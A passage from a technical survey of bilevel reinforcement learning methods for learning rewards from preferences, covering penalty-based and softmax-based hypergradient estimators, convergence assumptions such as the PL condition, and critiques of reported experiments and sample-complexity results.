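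- The first policy takes an actor-critic step on J, which is a policy-gradient step that uses the learned state values in place of observed returns. The second policy does the same but also moves against ∇_θ f/λ.
- Each value table moves its estimate for the current state towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

The reward parameters use the smallest step size, so the policies can keep up with a target that moves slowly.

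The algorithm also reduces τ during training. An entropy bonus makes the lower level easier to solve, but it changes which policy is optimal, which is a problem for a designer who wants an ordinary optimal policy. Zeng and colleagues prove that as τ approaches zero, the regularised optimum approaches the policy that, among those with the highest return, has the most entropy averaged over the states it visits. The limit therefore breaks ties between optimal policies without the optimistic or pessimistic assumption.

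In the two-action example, the limiting policy takes A half the time at φ = 0, always for positive φ, and never for negative φ. The upper objective is 0 at φ = 0 and 0.125 everywhere else, so its gradient is zero at every nonzero φ. An algorithm therefore has to find the right reward while τ is still large enough to smooth the objective. Zeng and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the Hessian of J is invertible for every policy and every τ, including τ = 0.

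The convergence theorem requires a very slow schedule, in which λ grows as k^(3/20) and τ shrinks as k^(−1/20) over k iterations. A million iterations multiply λ by about 8 and only halve τ. Reducing τ by a factor of ten would take 10²⁰ iterations.

### Goal placement and happy tweets

Zeng and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a 10 × 10 grid. The upper level places a goal, and the lower level trains an agent that loses reward in proportion to its squared distance from the goal. The upper objective gets worse as the goal moves away from the centre, but improves when the agent's policy favours moving down and right. They made the second effect strong enough that the best position for the goal is the bottom-right corner, and the algorithm found it.

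The "Partial SGD" baseline updates φ with only the direct gradient of f and holds the policy fixed. In this task, that gradient only pulls the goal towards the centre rather than the corner, so the method failed to reach the minimum. The full algorithm improved faster than baselines that estimated the policy's response by retraining it at slightly different goals, or that used a nested loop instead of a single one.

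In runs with τ held constant, a large value prevented progress towards the true optimum, and a smaller one still did worse than the decaying schedule. The grid experiment gives clear evidence for including the policy's response and for reducing τ over time, but it has only two upper-level parameters, so it gives little evidence about larger problems.

The second experiment trained a language model to write tweets with positive sentiment. The language model and the reward model were both small four-layer transformers. A rule-based sentiment analyser replaced human judges. It scored each text from −1 to 1, and the higher-scoring text in each pair counted as the preferred one. The same analyser also evaluated the final results.

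Here Partial SGD resembles standard RLHF, since both leave out the shift term. But standard RLHF, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, fits the reward model once, on texts from the initial language model, whereas Partial SGD alternates after every pair. The penalty method reached a better sentiment score than Partial SGD, and Zeng and colleagues report that standard RLHF also did substantially worse than the penalty method.

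The comparison with Partial SGD is more informative than the one with standard RLHF, because Partial SGD also collects fresh pairs throughout. Standard RLHF could lose simply because its reward model is never trained on the texts that the trained model writes. The experiment sets the entropy weight to zero, so it does not test the decaying schedule. The stated objective has no KL penalty either, and a sentiment score does not measure whether the tweets remained fluent or varied. As with the Atari games, the results are curves without a table of final scores.

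### Noise multiplied by λ

The two gradients ∇_φ J(φ, θ*) and ∇_φ J(φ, θ_λ) are averages over sampled trajectories, and they are almost equal when λ is large. The estimator subtracts one from the other and multiplies the difference by λ. Sampling noise does not shrink with the difference, so the noise in the result grows in proportion to λ.

In the two-action example, each sample contributes 1 if the policy takes A and 0 if it takes B. The table shows how many samples are needed to reduce the standard error to 10% of the hypergradient. Independent sampling draws one action from each policy. Shared sampling draws actions only from the best response and reweights each one by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies.

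| λ | Bias | Independent pairs needed | Shared samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | about 340,000 | about 14 |
| 100 | 0.08% | about 33 million | about 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.008% | about 3.3 billion | about 14 |

Estimating the Hessian in this example took about 700 samples for the same precision. With independent samples, the penalty method therefore avoids second derivatives but is much more affected by noise.

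With N independent samples, the bias falls as 1/λ and the noise rises as λ/√N, so the best λ grows as N^(1/4). The total error then falls as 1/N^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average.

Incomplete training has a similar effect. Suppose the trainer stops at θ = 1.99 instead of the best response θ* = 2, which changes the probability of A by about 0.001. At λ = 10, the estimate falls from 0.081 to 0.070. At λ = 100, it falls from 0.080 to about −0.025, so the designer would move the reward in the wrong direction.

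Using the same samples for both policies removes most of the sampling noise because the policies are so similar. In the example, a shared sample of A contributes λ(1 − p_λ/p*), or about 0.09, and a sample of B contributes nothing. Increasing λ brings p_λ/p* closer to 1, which cancels the effect of multiplying by λ. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) applies this idea by evaluating two nearby policies on the same weighted trajectories, which keeps the noise bounded as λ grows.

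Their algorithm stores one policy θ and a scaled displacement S, and uses θ + S/λ as the penalised policy. In the two-action example, S would approach −0.76. The designer can then raise λ without computing the tiny displacement from two separately trained sets of parameters.

The penalty also amplifies errors in the learned value functions, or critics. If each critic has an error of 0.01, their difference may also be wrong by about 0.01, and multiplying it by λ = 100 makes the error 1. Gaur and colleagues therefore train the critics as a pair too, with a base critic and a scaled difference, and prove a bound on the error in that difference. They update the reward, both policies and both critics in a single loop. Their analysis covers continuous states and finitely many actions, and requires a sufficiently strong KL penalty, which keeps the policies close to a reference policy.

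### Storing a second policy

The penalty method also needs memory for two policies, θ* and θ_λ. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, they take 168 gigabytes, not counting critics or the reward model. This is a fifth of what unrolling ten training steps would need, and it does not grow with the length of training.

Xiao and colleagues faced this difficulty in a different bilevel problem. They train a language model that answers questions by searching for documents over several turns, together with a retriever that selects the documents. The upper level trains the language model to give correct answers. The lower level trains the retriever to find documents that make the correct answer more probable. A standard penalty method would need two retrievers, one for the original lower-level objective and one for the penalised objective.

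Some earlier methods keep only the penalised retriever and assume that the best achievable lower-level loss barely changes with the upper-level parameters. Xiao and colleagues rejected this assumption after plotting the two objectives, because the retrieval loss varied substantially with the language model. They also found that the answer reward was fairly flat with respect to the retriever, so the penalty hardly moves the retriever and the two scaled gradients nearly cancel. Their method, BRIDGE, omits both gradients and stores a single retriever, which reduced the peak memory of a retriever update by 49.7%. They report that its gradient stayed closely aligned with that of the two-retriever version.

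BRIDGE omits the indirect part of the hypergradient. The two lower-level solutions normally differ by an amount of order 1/λ, so the difference still matters after it is multiplied by λ. The omission is safe only if the difference shrinks faster than 1/λ, as it would if the upper objective hardly depended on the lower-level solution. In reward shaping, where the indirect part is the whole hypergradient, the same omission would give a gradient of zero.

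Across seven question-answering benchmarks, BRIDGE's average share of exactly correct answers was higher than that of VT-Search, the strongest baseline, by 7.1 percentage points with a 3-billion-parameter model and by 2.3 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. VT-Search applies reinforcement learning to the language model but does not train the retriever, so the gain is evidence for training both, though it could occur without an accurate hypergradient.

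## Hypergradients from the softmax form of the optimal policy

A penalty method trains a second policy to determine how the best response changes. If the lower level has an entropy bonus, the optimal policy is a softmax of its action values, which is easy to differentiate, so the designer needs neither the second policy nor the Hessian. Yang and colleagues derive the resulting hypergradient for problems with finitely many states and actions.

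### Differentiating the softmax

Let V*(s) be the value of behaving optimally from state s, including entropy bonuses. It is a smoothed maximum of the action values,

V*(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q*(s, a)/τ).

The denominator of the softmax is therefore exp(V*(s)/τ), and taking logarithms gives

log π*(a|s) = (Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/τ, so ∇log π*(a|s) = (∇Q*(s, a) − ∇V*(s))/τ,

where ∇ is the total derivative with respect to φ. The shift term is built from exactly these derivatives of log π*. What remains is to find ∇Q* and ∇V*. Differentiating the definitions of Q* and V* gives

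∇Q*(s, a) = ∇r_φ(s, a) + γE[∇V*(s′)],

∇V*(s) = Σₐ π*(a|s) ∇Q*(s, a).

These are the usual equations for the value of a fixed policy, with the reward's gradient in place of the reward and no entropy bonus. ∇V*(s) is therefore the expected discounted sum of ∇r_φ along trajectories that start in s and follow π*. ∇Q*(s, a) is the same sum with the first action fixed at a. The change in the policy contributes no term, by the envelope theorem.

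For preference learning, the hypergradient becomes

∇f = E[∇_φ ℓ_φ] + (1/τ) E[ℓ_φ Σ (∇Q*(s, a) − ∇V*(s))],

where the sum runs over every step of both trajectories. Raising a reward parameter makes an action more likely if the parameter adds more to that action's long-run reward than to the policy's average from the same state.

In the two-action example, ∇r is 1 for A and 0 for B. There are no later steps, so ∇Q* has the same values and ∇V* is their average, p = 0.881. The derivative of log p is then (1 − 0.881)/0.5 = 0.238, and multiplying by p gives

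dp/dφ = p(1 − p)/τ = 0.21.

The upper objective changes with p at the rate p − 0.5 = 0.381, so the hypergradient is 0.080, as before.

Sampling noise depends on how the trainer obtains ∇V*. If the trainer computes it exactly from the action probabilities, about 14 sampled actions give dp/dφ to within 10%, compared with about 700 for the Hessian. If each estimate of ∇V* instead comes from one more sampled action, the same accuracy takes about 850 pairs of actions.

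### Why the derivative exists

Substituting the definition of Q* into that of V* gives the soft Bellman equation,

V*(s) = τ log Σₐ exp((r_φ(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)])/τ).

The right-hand side turns any table of state values into a new table. If two tables differ by at most δ in every state, the discounted values inside the exponentials differ by at most γδ. Adding a constant to every action's value adds the same constant to the smoothed maximum, so the two new tables also differ by at most γδ. The map is therefore a contraction, meaning it shrinks the gap between any two tables by at least a fixed factor, and repeating it from any starting table converges to V*. At γ = 0.9, 44 repetitions reduce the error to at most 1% of its initial size.

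The contraction also guarantees that the derivative exists. Implicit differentiation of the soft Bellman equation requires I − γP to be invertible, where P is the matrix of state transition probabilities under π*. Each row of P sums to 1, so multiplying a nonzero vector by γP reduces its largest absolute entry. No nonzero vector can therefore equal its own product with γP, so I − γP is invertible for every reward. This argument does not require −J to be convex or the Hessian with respect to θ to be nonsingular.

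The inverse equals another Neumann series, I + γP + γ²P² + …, in which each extra term corresponds to running the policy for one more step. The error after n terms is at most γⁿ, so at γ = 0.99 the series needs 459 terms for 1% accuracy, whatever the temperature. Rare actions do not slow it down, unlike the Neumann series for the Hessian, which needed about 25,000 terms in the earlier two-state example because one action had become very rare.

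### With and without a model of the environment

Yang and colleagues' first algorithm, M-SoBiRL, assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities. Each round has four steps:

1. Take one gradient step towards the solution of a linear system in (I − γP)ᵀ, starting from the previous round's estimate.
2. Use the new estimate to compute the hypergradient, and update φ.
3. Apply the soft Bellman map N times under the new reward, starting from the previous action values.
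4. Take the softmax of the result to get the new policy.

As with the Hessian, the transposed system has one unknown vector however many parameters the reward has. Each round solves the system and the policy only approximately. Step 3 shrinks the old error in the action values by a factor of γᴺ, and the change in the reward adds only a little new error, so N can stay constant as the required accuracy increases. Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a random problem with 10 states, five actions and 100 upper-level parameters, and the hypergradient shrank as expected. This was an easy case because they used γ = 0.5, which means every application of the map halves the error.

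The second algorithm, SoBiRL, needs no transition probabilities. It trains the policy until it is close to optimal, runs it to estimate ∇Q* and ∇V*, and then updates the reward. The stochastic version assumes a simulator that can start from any chosen state and action, because the loss ℓ_φ depends on the continuation of each compared trajectory, and a sample of ∇Q* taken from the same continuation would be correlated with the loss. This version also uses momentum, which combines each noisy hypergradient with earlier ones.

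For neural networks, Yang and colleagues simplify the formula further. They keep only the first step of the two value functions, replacing ∇Q* − ∇V* with

∇r_φ(s, a) − Σₐ′ π(a′|s) ∇r_φ(s, a′).

The shortened formula drops every delayed effect of the reward. Suppose action A gives no immediate reward but leads to a state that gives reward φ one step later, while B never leads to any reward. With γ = 0.9, φ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the true dp/dφ is 0.219, but the shortened formula gives zero. It also gives zero for any reward that depends only on the state, because the two terms then cancel.

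### Observing a follower from outside

*Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) uses the same derivative in a setting where the leader may not control the follower's training. The problem also includes a random context, such as the weather or a household's tastes. The leader chooses one φ for all contexts, the follower best-responds in each context, and the upper objective averages over contexts.

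Their algorithm, HPGD, samples a context, a state and an action, and observes trajectories from the follower's policy, stopping each one after a random number of steps. If a trajectory reaches step t with probability γᵗ, the undiscounted sum of its reward gradients is an unbiased estimate of the infinite discounted sum. When φ also affects the transition probabilities, the derivative gains a term that weights the change in the log-probability of each next state by that state's value.

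The follower can use any training method that brings its policy within a distance δ of the optimum. Thoma and colleagues prove that the resulting bias in the hypergradient grows in proportion to δ. Sampling more trajectories from the same policy does not reduce this bias.

If the leader does control the training, a second algorithm can avoid most of it. The follower usually stops after a short run of soft Q-learning, which learns action values from sampled steps, but sometimes continues to a later pair of checkpoints, with a probability that halves for each longer run. The leader divides the difference between the hypergradients at those two checkpoints by the probability of having gone that far, and adds the result to the estimate from the short run. On average, this equals the estimate from the longest run, but the expected number of training steps grows as K² instead of K2ᴷ, where each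 increase of K by 2 halves the bias. At K = 10, this is 100 steps instead of about 10,000, ignoring constants. The variance is higher, however, because the rare long runs make large corrections.

Thoma and colleagues tested HPGD in a grid world with four rooms. The follower heads for one of two goals, chosen at random, and one move in three goes in a random direction. The leader can penalise the follower in any cell to steer it through a marked cell, but the penalties count against the leader's own objective. They compared HPGD with two baselines. Adaptive Model Design computes the exact hypergradient from full knowledge of the environment, and the other baseline estimates it by comparing upper-level values at two nearby settings of φ.

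HPGD reached a better solution than both baselines. It steered the follower when the task was the first goal, whereas the baselines succeeded only for the second goal, whose shortest route needed little intervention. Thoma and colleagues think sampling noise let HPGD escape a local optimum. The result does not show that sampled hypergradients are more accurate than exact ones, and adding noise to the exact method might have had the same effect.

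### Results on Atari and MuJoCo

Yang and colleagues compared SoBiRL with HPGD, the penalty method PBRL and the alternating method DRLHF on three Atari games and three robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine. All four methods learned a reward from up to 3,000 pairs of 25-step segments, starting with 600. The preferred segment in each pair was always the one with the higher true return. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trained the policies for all four methods, and a separate SAC learner received the true reward. The table gives average true returns over five seeds.

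| Task | SoBiRL | HPGD | PBRL | DRLHF | SAC with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 8,460 | 7,504 | 6,798 | 6,125 | 9,780 |
| Seaquest | 747 | 728 | 651 | 562 | 891 |
| SpaceInvaders | 596 | 602 | 554 | 484 | 784 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,284 | 3,976 | 4,023 | 3,467 | 5,770 |
| Walker2d | 2,996 | 2,488 | 2,258 | 2,389 | 4,553 |
| Hopper | 2,812 | 2,803 | 2,799 | 2,456 | 2,208 |

SoBiRL beat DRLHF in every task, by 15% to 38%. The two methods again used the same policy trainer, which helps isolate the effect of the shift term. SoBiRL's lead over HPGD is less certain, because both estimate the same hypergradient and each varied by almost 2,000 points between seeds in BeamRider. Yang and colleagues describe SoBiRL as on a par with SAC, but it reached only 66% to 86% of SAC's return in five of the six tasks.

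In BeamRider, DRLHF's reward model predicted about 85% of preferences correctly, while SoBiRL's predicted about 54%, little better than chance. Yang and colleagues explain that the fit term exploits the known preferences while the shift term explores rewards that might produce a better policy. But the upper objective f is the loss on preference predictions, so a method that solved the bilevel problem better should normally predict preferences better. Unless SoBiRL's pairs were much harder to judge, its higher return probably did not come from a lower f.

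The practical algorithm also differs from the derivation in ways that could matter here. It computes the hypergradient from a buffer that includes comparisons from earlier policies, while the formula requires trajectories from the current one. SAC adjusts τ during training, so the lower-level problem keeps changing. The description of the Atari reward network mentions only screen images as input. Unless the action entered the network in some other way, the shortened shift term would have been zero in all three games. Running the algorithm with that term removed, and again with random noise in its place, would show whether the term caused the gain.

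### Policies that cannot represent the softmax

The derivation treats the policy as a table that can hold any probabilities. A neural network may not be able to represent the exact softmax, and the best policy it can represent may then change differently as the reward changes. Saxena and colleagues address this problem with Approximate Hypergradient Optimization (AHO), which also handles continuous states and actions.

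They compare the best available policy π with the Boltzmann policy πᴮ, the softmax of π's own action values. Two numbers bound the mismatch in every state:

- ε_kl bounds the average of |log πᴮ − log π|, the difference between the two policies' log-probabilities.
- ε_fd bounds the average size of ∇log πᴮ − ∇log π, the difference in how those log-probabilities respond to the reward.

Both averages are over actions drawn from π. The second number is needed because two policies can agree at the current reward but differ when the reward changes. Both numbers are zero if the network can represent every Boltzmann policy.

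The mismatch breaks the recursion for ∇V*. The value of π is lower than the smoothed maximum of its action values by τ times KL(π ‖ πᴮ), and the derivative of this divergence does not follow a Bellman equation. AHO omits this term and defines two substitutes for the missing derivatives, U for states and W for state–action pairs, which are discounted sums of ∇r_φ under πᴮ. Since πᴮ is not available, the algorithm runs the trained policy instead and learns U and W much as Q-learning learns action values, with ∇r_φ as the reward.

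A small example shows what this can get wrong. Two states are equally common, and each offers a single choice between actions A and B. Action A gives a reward of φ in the first state and 0 in the second, while B always gives 0. The network can only represent policies that choose A with the same probability p in both states. At φ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the optimal value is p = 0.731, and the table shows how p changes with φ.

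| State | True dp/dφ | AHO's dp/dφ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.197 | 0.393 |
| Second | 0.197 | 0 |
| Average | 0.197 | 0.197 |

AHO cannot account for the fact that a reward in the first state also changes behaviour in the second. It still gives the correct hypergradient here if the upper objective weights the states equally. If the objective counts only the first state, AHO gives twice the correct value, and if it counts only the second, AHO gives zero.

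Saxena and colleagues prove that the hypergradient's error is at most a constant times ε_kl plus another constant times ε_fd. More data does not remove this error, and the constants can be very large. With their experimental settings (γ = 0.99, 50-step segments and rewards between −1 and 1), the bound allows an error of about two million times ε_fd. This is a worst case, but the theorem offers little practical assurance unless the network represents the softmax almost perfectly. The proof also assumes that the Hessian is invertible at the chosen optimum, although the algorithm never computes this Hessian.

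### The AHO experiments

Saxena and colleagues tested AHO on two simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. A scripted teacher compared pairs of 50-step segments and always chose the one with the higher true return. Each run was limited to 500 comparisons, with new ones every 20,000 environment steps. The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each with about 130,000 parameters, and the algorithm selected the pairs on which the networks disagreed most.

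The only baseline was a penalty method that Gaur and colleagues published in 2025. After 500,000 steps, AHO had the higher evaluation return on both tasks, averaged over five seeds. Saxena and colleagues present the learning curves as support for AHO's better sample complexity, but two tasks and one baseline are weak evidence. The 2025 method has the noise problem described earlier, and the comparison omits the later version with shared samples. It also omits an alternating method, so it does not establish whether the shift term helped.

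They left out A-PARL because its Hessian would not have fitted on their 11-gigabyte graphics processor, and because using Hessian-vector products instead would have meant computing several of them through the policy and value networks for each reward update. AHO's reward update needs only a backward pass through the much smaller reward networks.

The temperature raises another doubt. The experiments set τ = 100, which the paper lists among the settings specific to AHO. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, optimal action values in the same state can differ by at most 200, so the softmax would make the best action at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the worst. A policy that random would hardly be able to walk. Policy training more likely used a lower temperature, with τ = 100 applied only to the reward update, where it divides the shift term by 100. The update would then be mostly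 the fit term with a small correction, not the hypergradient of the problem the policy was solving. Reward training also stopped early whenever the model reached 97% accuracy, whereas Yang and colleagues reported 54%.

### Low temperatures and unfinished training

A nearly deterministic policy requires a small τ, but the softmax formula divides by τ, so a small τ magnifies any error in ∇Q* − ∇V*. Errors in the action values make the result less accurate still, because they change the probabilities in the formula. Suppose the trainer overestimates the value of A by 0.05 in the two-action example. The two rows below have the same true policy, p = 0.881.

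| τ | φ | True dp/dφ | Estimated dp/dφ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.210 | 0.194 | −7% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.100 | 0.903 | −57% |

Yang and colleagues' bound on how fast the optimal policy can change with the reward is proportional to 1/(τ(1 − γ)). A low temperature and a long horizon therefore both force the designer to take smaller steps in φ. Lowering τ while holding φ at 1 can also make the gradient very small. At τ = 0.1, dp/dφ is only about 0.0005.

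The formula also assumes that the policy is already optimal. In the two-action example, it is less affected by unfinished training than the implicit formula, because the logit's response is 1/τ = 2 wherever training stops, whereas the implicit formula's response could have the wrong sign. But the hypergradient also depends on p, which is wrong if training stops early. Stopping at θ = 1 gives 0.091 instead of 0.080, and stopping at θ = −1 gives −0.091, so the designer would raise φ when it should be lowered. In longer problems, ∇Q* depends on what the policy does in later states, so unfinished training distorts the response too.

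## Convexity assumptions and convergence guarantees

All the methods described so far need a policy close to the best response, and most of them need the best response to change smoothly with the reward. Whether training can produce such a policy, and how quickly, depends on the shape of J as a function of θ. Convergence theorems make assumptions about this shape, and researchers disagree about which ones hold for real policies.

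### Strong convexity

Suppose −J is strongly convex, with curvature of at least μ everywhere. Then there is exactly one best response, and the Hessian is invertible at every θ, so the implicit formula applies without further checks. When the reward parameters change slightly, the best response moves by at most M/μ times as much, where M is the largest norm of the mixed derivative. The distance from θ to the best response is at most the norm of the policy gradient divided by μ, so a trainer can use the gradient to decide when to stop.

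Without strong convexity, the gradient can be small even far from the optimum. In the two-action example with φ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the curvature at the optimum is 0.0525, and the policy gradient at θ = −10 is only 0.00027. If the curvature were at least 0.0525 everywhere, a gradient this small would mean that θ was within about 0.005 of the optimum, but it is 12 away.

In this example, −J is not strongly convex for any μ, because J stays between 0 and about 1.06 for every θ, whereas a strongly concave function falls without limit as θ moves away from its maximum. For the same reason, −J cannot be strongly convex for any policy with bounded rewards and unbounded parameters.

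Part of the difficulty comes from describing the policy by its logit. As a function of the probability p, J has second derivative −τ/(p(1 − p)), which is at most −4τ (−2 here). The one-step problem is therefore strongly concave in the action probabilities but not in the logits. Longer problems lack this property for the same reason that the value penalty lacks it.

### The PL condition

The PL condition drops convexity and keeps a link between the gradient and the gap. It requires a constant μ > 0 such that, for every θ,

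½‖∇_θ J(φ, θ)‖² ≥ μ [max J(φ, θ′) − J(φ, θ)].

A policy with a zero gradient must then be optimal, so J has no suboptimal local maxima. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, a gradient step of size 1/L raises J by at least ‖∇J‖²/(2L). By the condition on μ, this increase is at least μ/L times the gap. Each step therefore multiplies the gap by at most 1 − μ/L, as it would under strong convexity.

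The PL condition does not guarantee a unique optimum. For example, J = −½(θ_A − θ_B − 2)², with one logit for each action, has a squared gradient norm equal to four times the optimality gap. It therefore satisfies the condition with μ = 2, but every point on the line θ_A − θ_B = 2 is optimal. These optima all represent the same policy, so the ambiguity is harmless. If they represented different policies, f could take several values at the same φ, and the hypergradient would not be well defined.

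For this reason, Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the lower level of A-PARL satisfies the PL condition and has a unique optimum and a Hessian with eigenvalues bounded away from zero. The PL condition ensures that the inner loop converges, uniqueness makes f a function of φ, and the eigenvalue bound makes the Hessian invertible, so the formula for dθ*/dφ is valid.

### Testing PL on the two-action example

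The largest μ that works at a given θ is the squared gradient divided by twice the gap. The values below are for φ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

| θ | Squared gradient | Gap to the optimum | Largest possible μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 2 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.0525 |
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.217 | 0.14 |
| −2 | 0.044 | 0.762 | 0.029 |
| −5 | 0.00054 | 1.037 | 0.00026 |
| −10 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.063 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The ratio tends to zero as θ falls, so no positive constant works for every θ. In practice, this creates a long plateau. With a step size of 1, exact gradient ascent takes about 60 steps to reach θ = 0 from θ = −5, but about 4,000 from θ = −10. A trainer who ran a few hundred steps from θ = −10 would see almost no change and might conclude that the policy had converged.

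The constant also depends on the reward. The curvature at the optimum falls from 0.0525 at φ = 1 to about 0.00002 at φ = 5, where θ* = 10. So even if training always started close to the optimum, no single constant would cover every reward, although bounding φ would provide one.

The PL condition fails over the full parameter space whenever the return is bounded and the parameters can move arbitrarily far from every optimum. The condition implies that the optimality gap is at least μ/2 times the squared distance to the nearest optimum. Since the gap is bounded and the distance is not, no positive μ satisfies this bound everywhere.

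### A disagreement over PL

Chakraborty and colleagues write that the value function satisfies the PL condition under common policy parameterisations, and cite two earlier papers on policy gradients. Zeng and colleagues write that it does not, and that the return may satisfy only a weaker gradient domination property. Yang and colleagues write that researchers have established only a non-uniform PL condition, in which μ depends on the policy. They credit Shen and colleagues with the point that this makes the hypergradient ambiguous. All three papers cite 2020 work by Mei and colleagues in support.

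The example supports the critics. According to Zeng and colleagues, Mei and colleagues found that the constant for an entropy-regularised softmax policy is proportional to the square of the smallest action probability. At θ = −10 the policy takes A with probability 0.000045, whose square is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the ratio in the table is 17 times that. A uniform constant therefore exists only if every action keeps some minimum probability throughout training. Chakraborty and colleagues could have assumed such a minimum, but they would then have needed to prove that the policy never goes below it.

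Yang and colleagues' word "ambiguous" applies to the general implicit method, which relies on strong convexity or uniform PL to ensure that the hypergradient exists. In the finite, entropy-regularised case, it follows from their own contraction argument that the hypergradient exists for every reward, including φ = 5 in the example. The lack of a uniform constant still affects how long training takes and how accurately the hypergradient can be estimated in that case.

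### Hessians that are never singular

The assumption about the Hessian also makes −J strongly convex if it holds for every θ, although Chakraborty and colleagues describe J as non-convex. They require every eigenvalue to be either at least some μ̂ or at most −μ̂. Eigenvalues vary continuously with θ, so none can change sign without passing through zero, which the assumption rules out. Since they are all negative at the best response, they must be negative everywhere.

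Zeng and colleagues assume that the Hessian is invertible at every policy and temperature. They caution that this is not strong convexity, since it restricts only the size of the curvature and not its sign. The continuity argument also applies to their assumption whenever J has a maximum at a finite θ. In the two-action example, the Hessian is positive at θ = −1, zero at about θ = −0.76, and negative at θ = 2. Their analysis also gives each action its own logit, which by itself makes the Hessian singular at every θ.

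The algorithms need much weaker conditions than their convergence proofs assume. A-PARL uses the Hessian only at the end of each inner loop, and Zeng and colleagues' method never computes it. For the hypergradient formula, it would be enough for the Hessian to be invertible near the best response once one logit in each state is fixed. The convergence proofs would then have to show that training reaches this neighbourhood and stays there.

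### Curvature near a reference policy

Gaur and colleagues (2026) give such a proof. They show by counterexample that a smooth policy with positive action probabilities and exactly representable values can still have a suboptimal stationary point, which violates the PL condition. They then derive curvature from the KL penalty instead of assuming it.

The derivation starts at the reference policy, where the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero. Its curvature there is positive in every direction if each parameter has a distinct effect on the action probabilities, which the trainer can check from sampled states before training. Bounds on the network's derivatives guarantee that the curvature stays positive within a ball around the starting parameters. With a large enough penalty weight, this curvature outweighs any opposite curvature from the reward. Gaur and colleagues show that, with high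 probability, the policy parameters stay inside this ball throughout training.

The two-action example works in a similar way, because an entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty towards the reference policy θ = 0, which takes both actions equally often. For φ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the curvature of −J is at least 0.0525 between θ = 0 and the optimum at θ = 2. Training that starts at the reference policy and takes moderate steps therefore never reaches the plateau.

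At φ = 5, the same temperature gives almost no curvature at the optimum. Raising τ to 2.5 returns the optimum to θ = 2, with a curvature of 0.26, but the policy then takes A with probability 0.881 instead of 0.99995. The penalty that makes the problem tractable also prevents the policy from choosing the better action almost every time. Gaur and colleagues' conditions similarly keep the best response close to the reference, within a quarter of the ball's radius. A fine-tuned language model may be meant to stay near its reference, but a robot policy that starts from random behaviour has to move far from it.

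### Comparing the rates

Here, sample complexity means the number of environment samples needed to bring the squared hypergradient norm below ε. Halving the norm requires reducing ε by a factor of four, so a method with complexity ε⁻² needs 4² = 16 times as many samples. The table omits logarithmic factors.

| Method | Condition on the lower level | Derivatives | Loop | Sample complexity | Increase in samples to halve the norm |
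|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues, A-PARL | PL, unique optimum, invertible Hessian | first and second | nested | not derived | – |
| Shen and colleagues, PBRL | regularised, finite states and actions | first | nested | not derived | – |
| Thoma and colleagues, HPGD | regularised, finite states and actions | first | nested | ε⁻⁴ | 256 times |
| Yang and colleagues, stochastic SoBiRL | regularised, finite states and actions | first | nested | ε⁻³·⁵ | 128 times |
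| Gaur and colleagues, 2025 | uniform PL | first | nested | ε⁻³ | 64 times |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed τ | PL constant proportional to τ, invertible Hessian | first | single | ε⁻³ | 64 times |
| Saxena and colleagues, AHO | regularised, policy class close to the softmax | first | nested | ε⁻² | 16 times |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2026 | strong KL penalty, start at the reference | first | single | ε⁻² | 16 times |
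| Zeng and colleagues, decaying τ | as for fixed τ | first | single | ε⁻¹⁰ | about 1 million times |

A-PARL has no entry because its theorem assumes exact derivatives. The theorem shows that the average squared hypergradient falls as 1/T over T reward updates. Chakraborty and colleagues call this rate a sample complexity in their abstract, but T counts updates, not environment samples.

The 2025 method needs about ε⁻³ samples because its penalty multiplies the noise by λ. With n samples per reward update, the squared bias is of order 1/λ² and the squared noise is of order λ²/n. Reducing both to ε requires λ² = 1/ε and n = 1/ε². The method makes about 1/ε reward updates, so it uses about ε⁻³ samples in total.

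Saxena and colleagues avoid λ by using the softmax form of the optimal policy, so each update needs only about 1/ε samples and the total is 1/ε². This rate holds only until the error reaches the floor caused by a limited policy class. The 2026 analysis reaches the same total by using shared trajectories, which keep the noise bounded as λ grows. The algorithm can therefore make about 1/ε² small updates with batches that hardly grow.

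Zeng and colleagues point out that nested methods require the designer to choose the target accuracy in advance, because it determines the length of the inner loop. Running the algorithm for longer then does not improve the guarantee, a practical drawback that the exponents do not reflect. Their own single-loop method reduces its step sizes as it runs and needs no target accuracy.

Gaur and colleagues also tested their rate on a small problem that satisfies their conditions, with continuous states and two actions, and computed the exact hypergradient during training. Over ten seeds, its average squared norm fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, as a complexity of ε⁻² implies. They also report higher returns than an adapted version of the 2025 method on Walker Walk, the simulated two-legged walker, over five seeds. However, the theorem covers only finitely many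 actions, and the walker's actions are continuous.

The exponent may be hard to improve further. Gaur and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Ji showing that first-order methods of a standard type need at least order ε⁻² noisy gradients in the worst case, even when the lower level is strongly convex. They note that this does not prove their own method optimal, because the problem classes differ. Zeng and colleagues mention a momentum method that reaches ε⁻¹·⁵ under strong convexity, so the lower bound must depend on assumptions about the noise.

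### Conflicting comparison tables

Most of these papers include a table of earlier results, but the tables are inconsistent. Saxena and colleagues place the PL assumption of the 2025 method on the upper-level objective and list removing it as one of their contributions. In their 2026 analysis, Gaur and colleagues place the same assumption on the lower level, although the same three people wrote both papers. The discrepancy may arise because penalty methods combine the two objectives.

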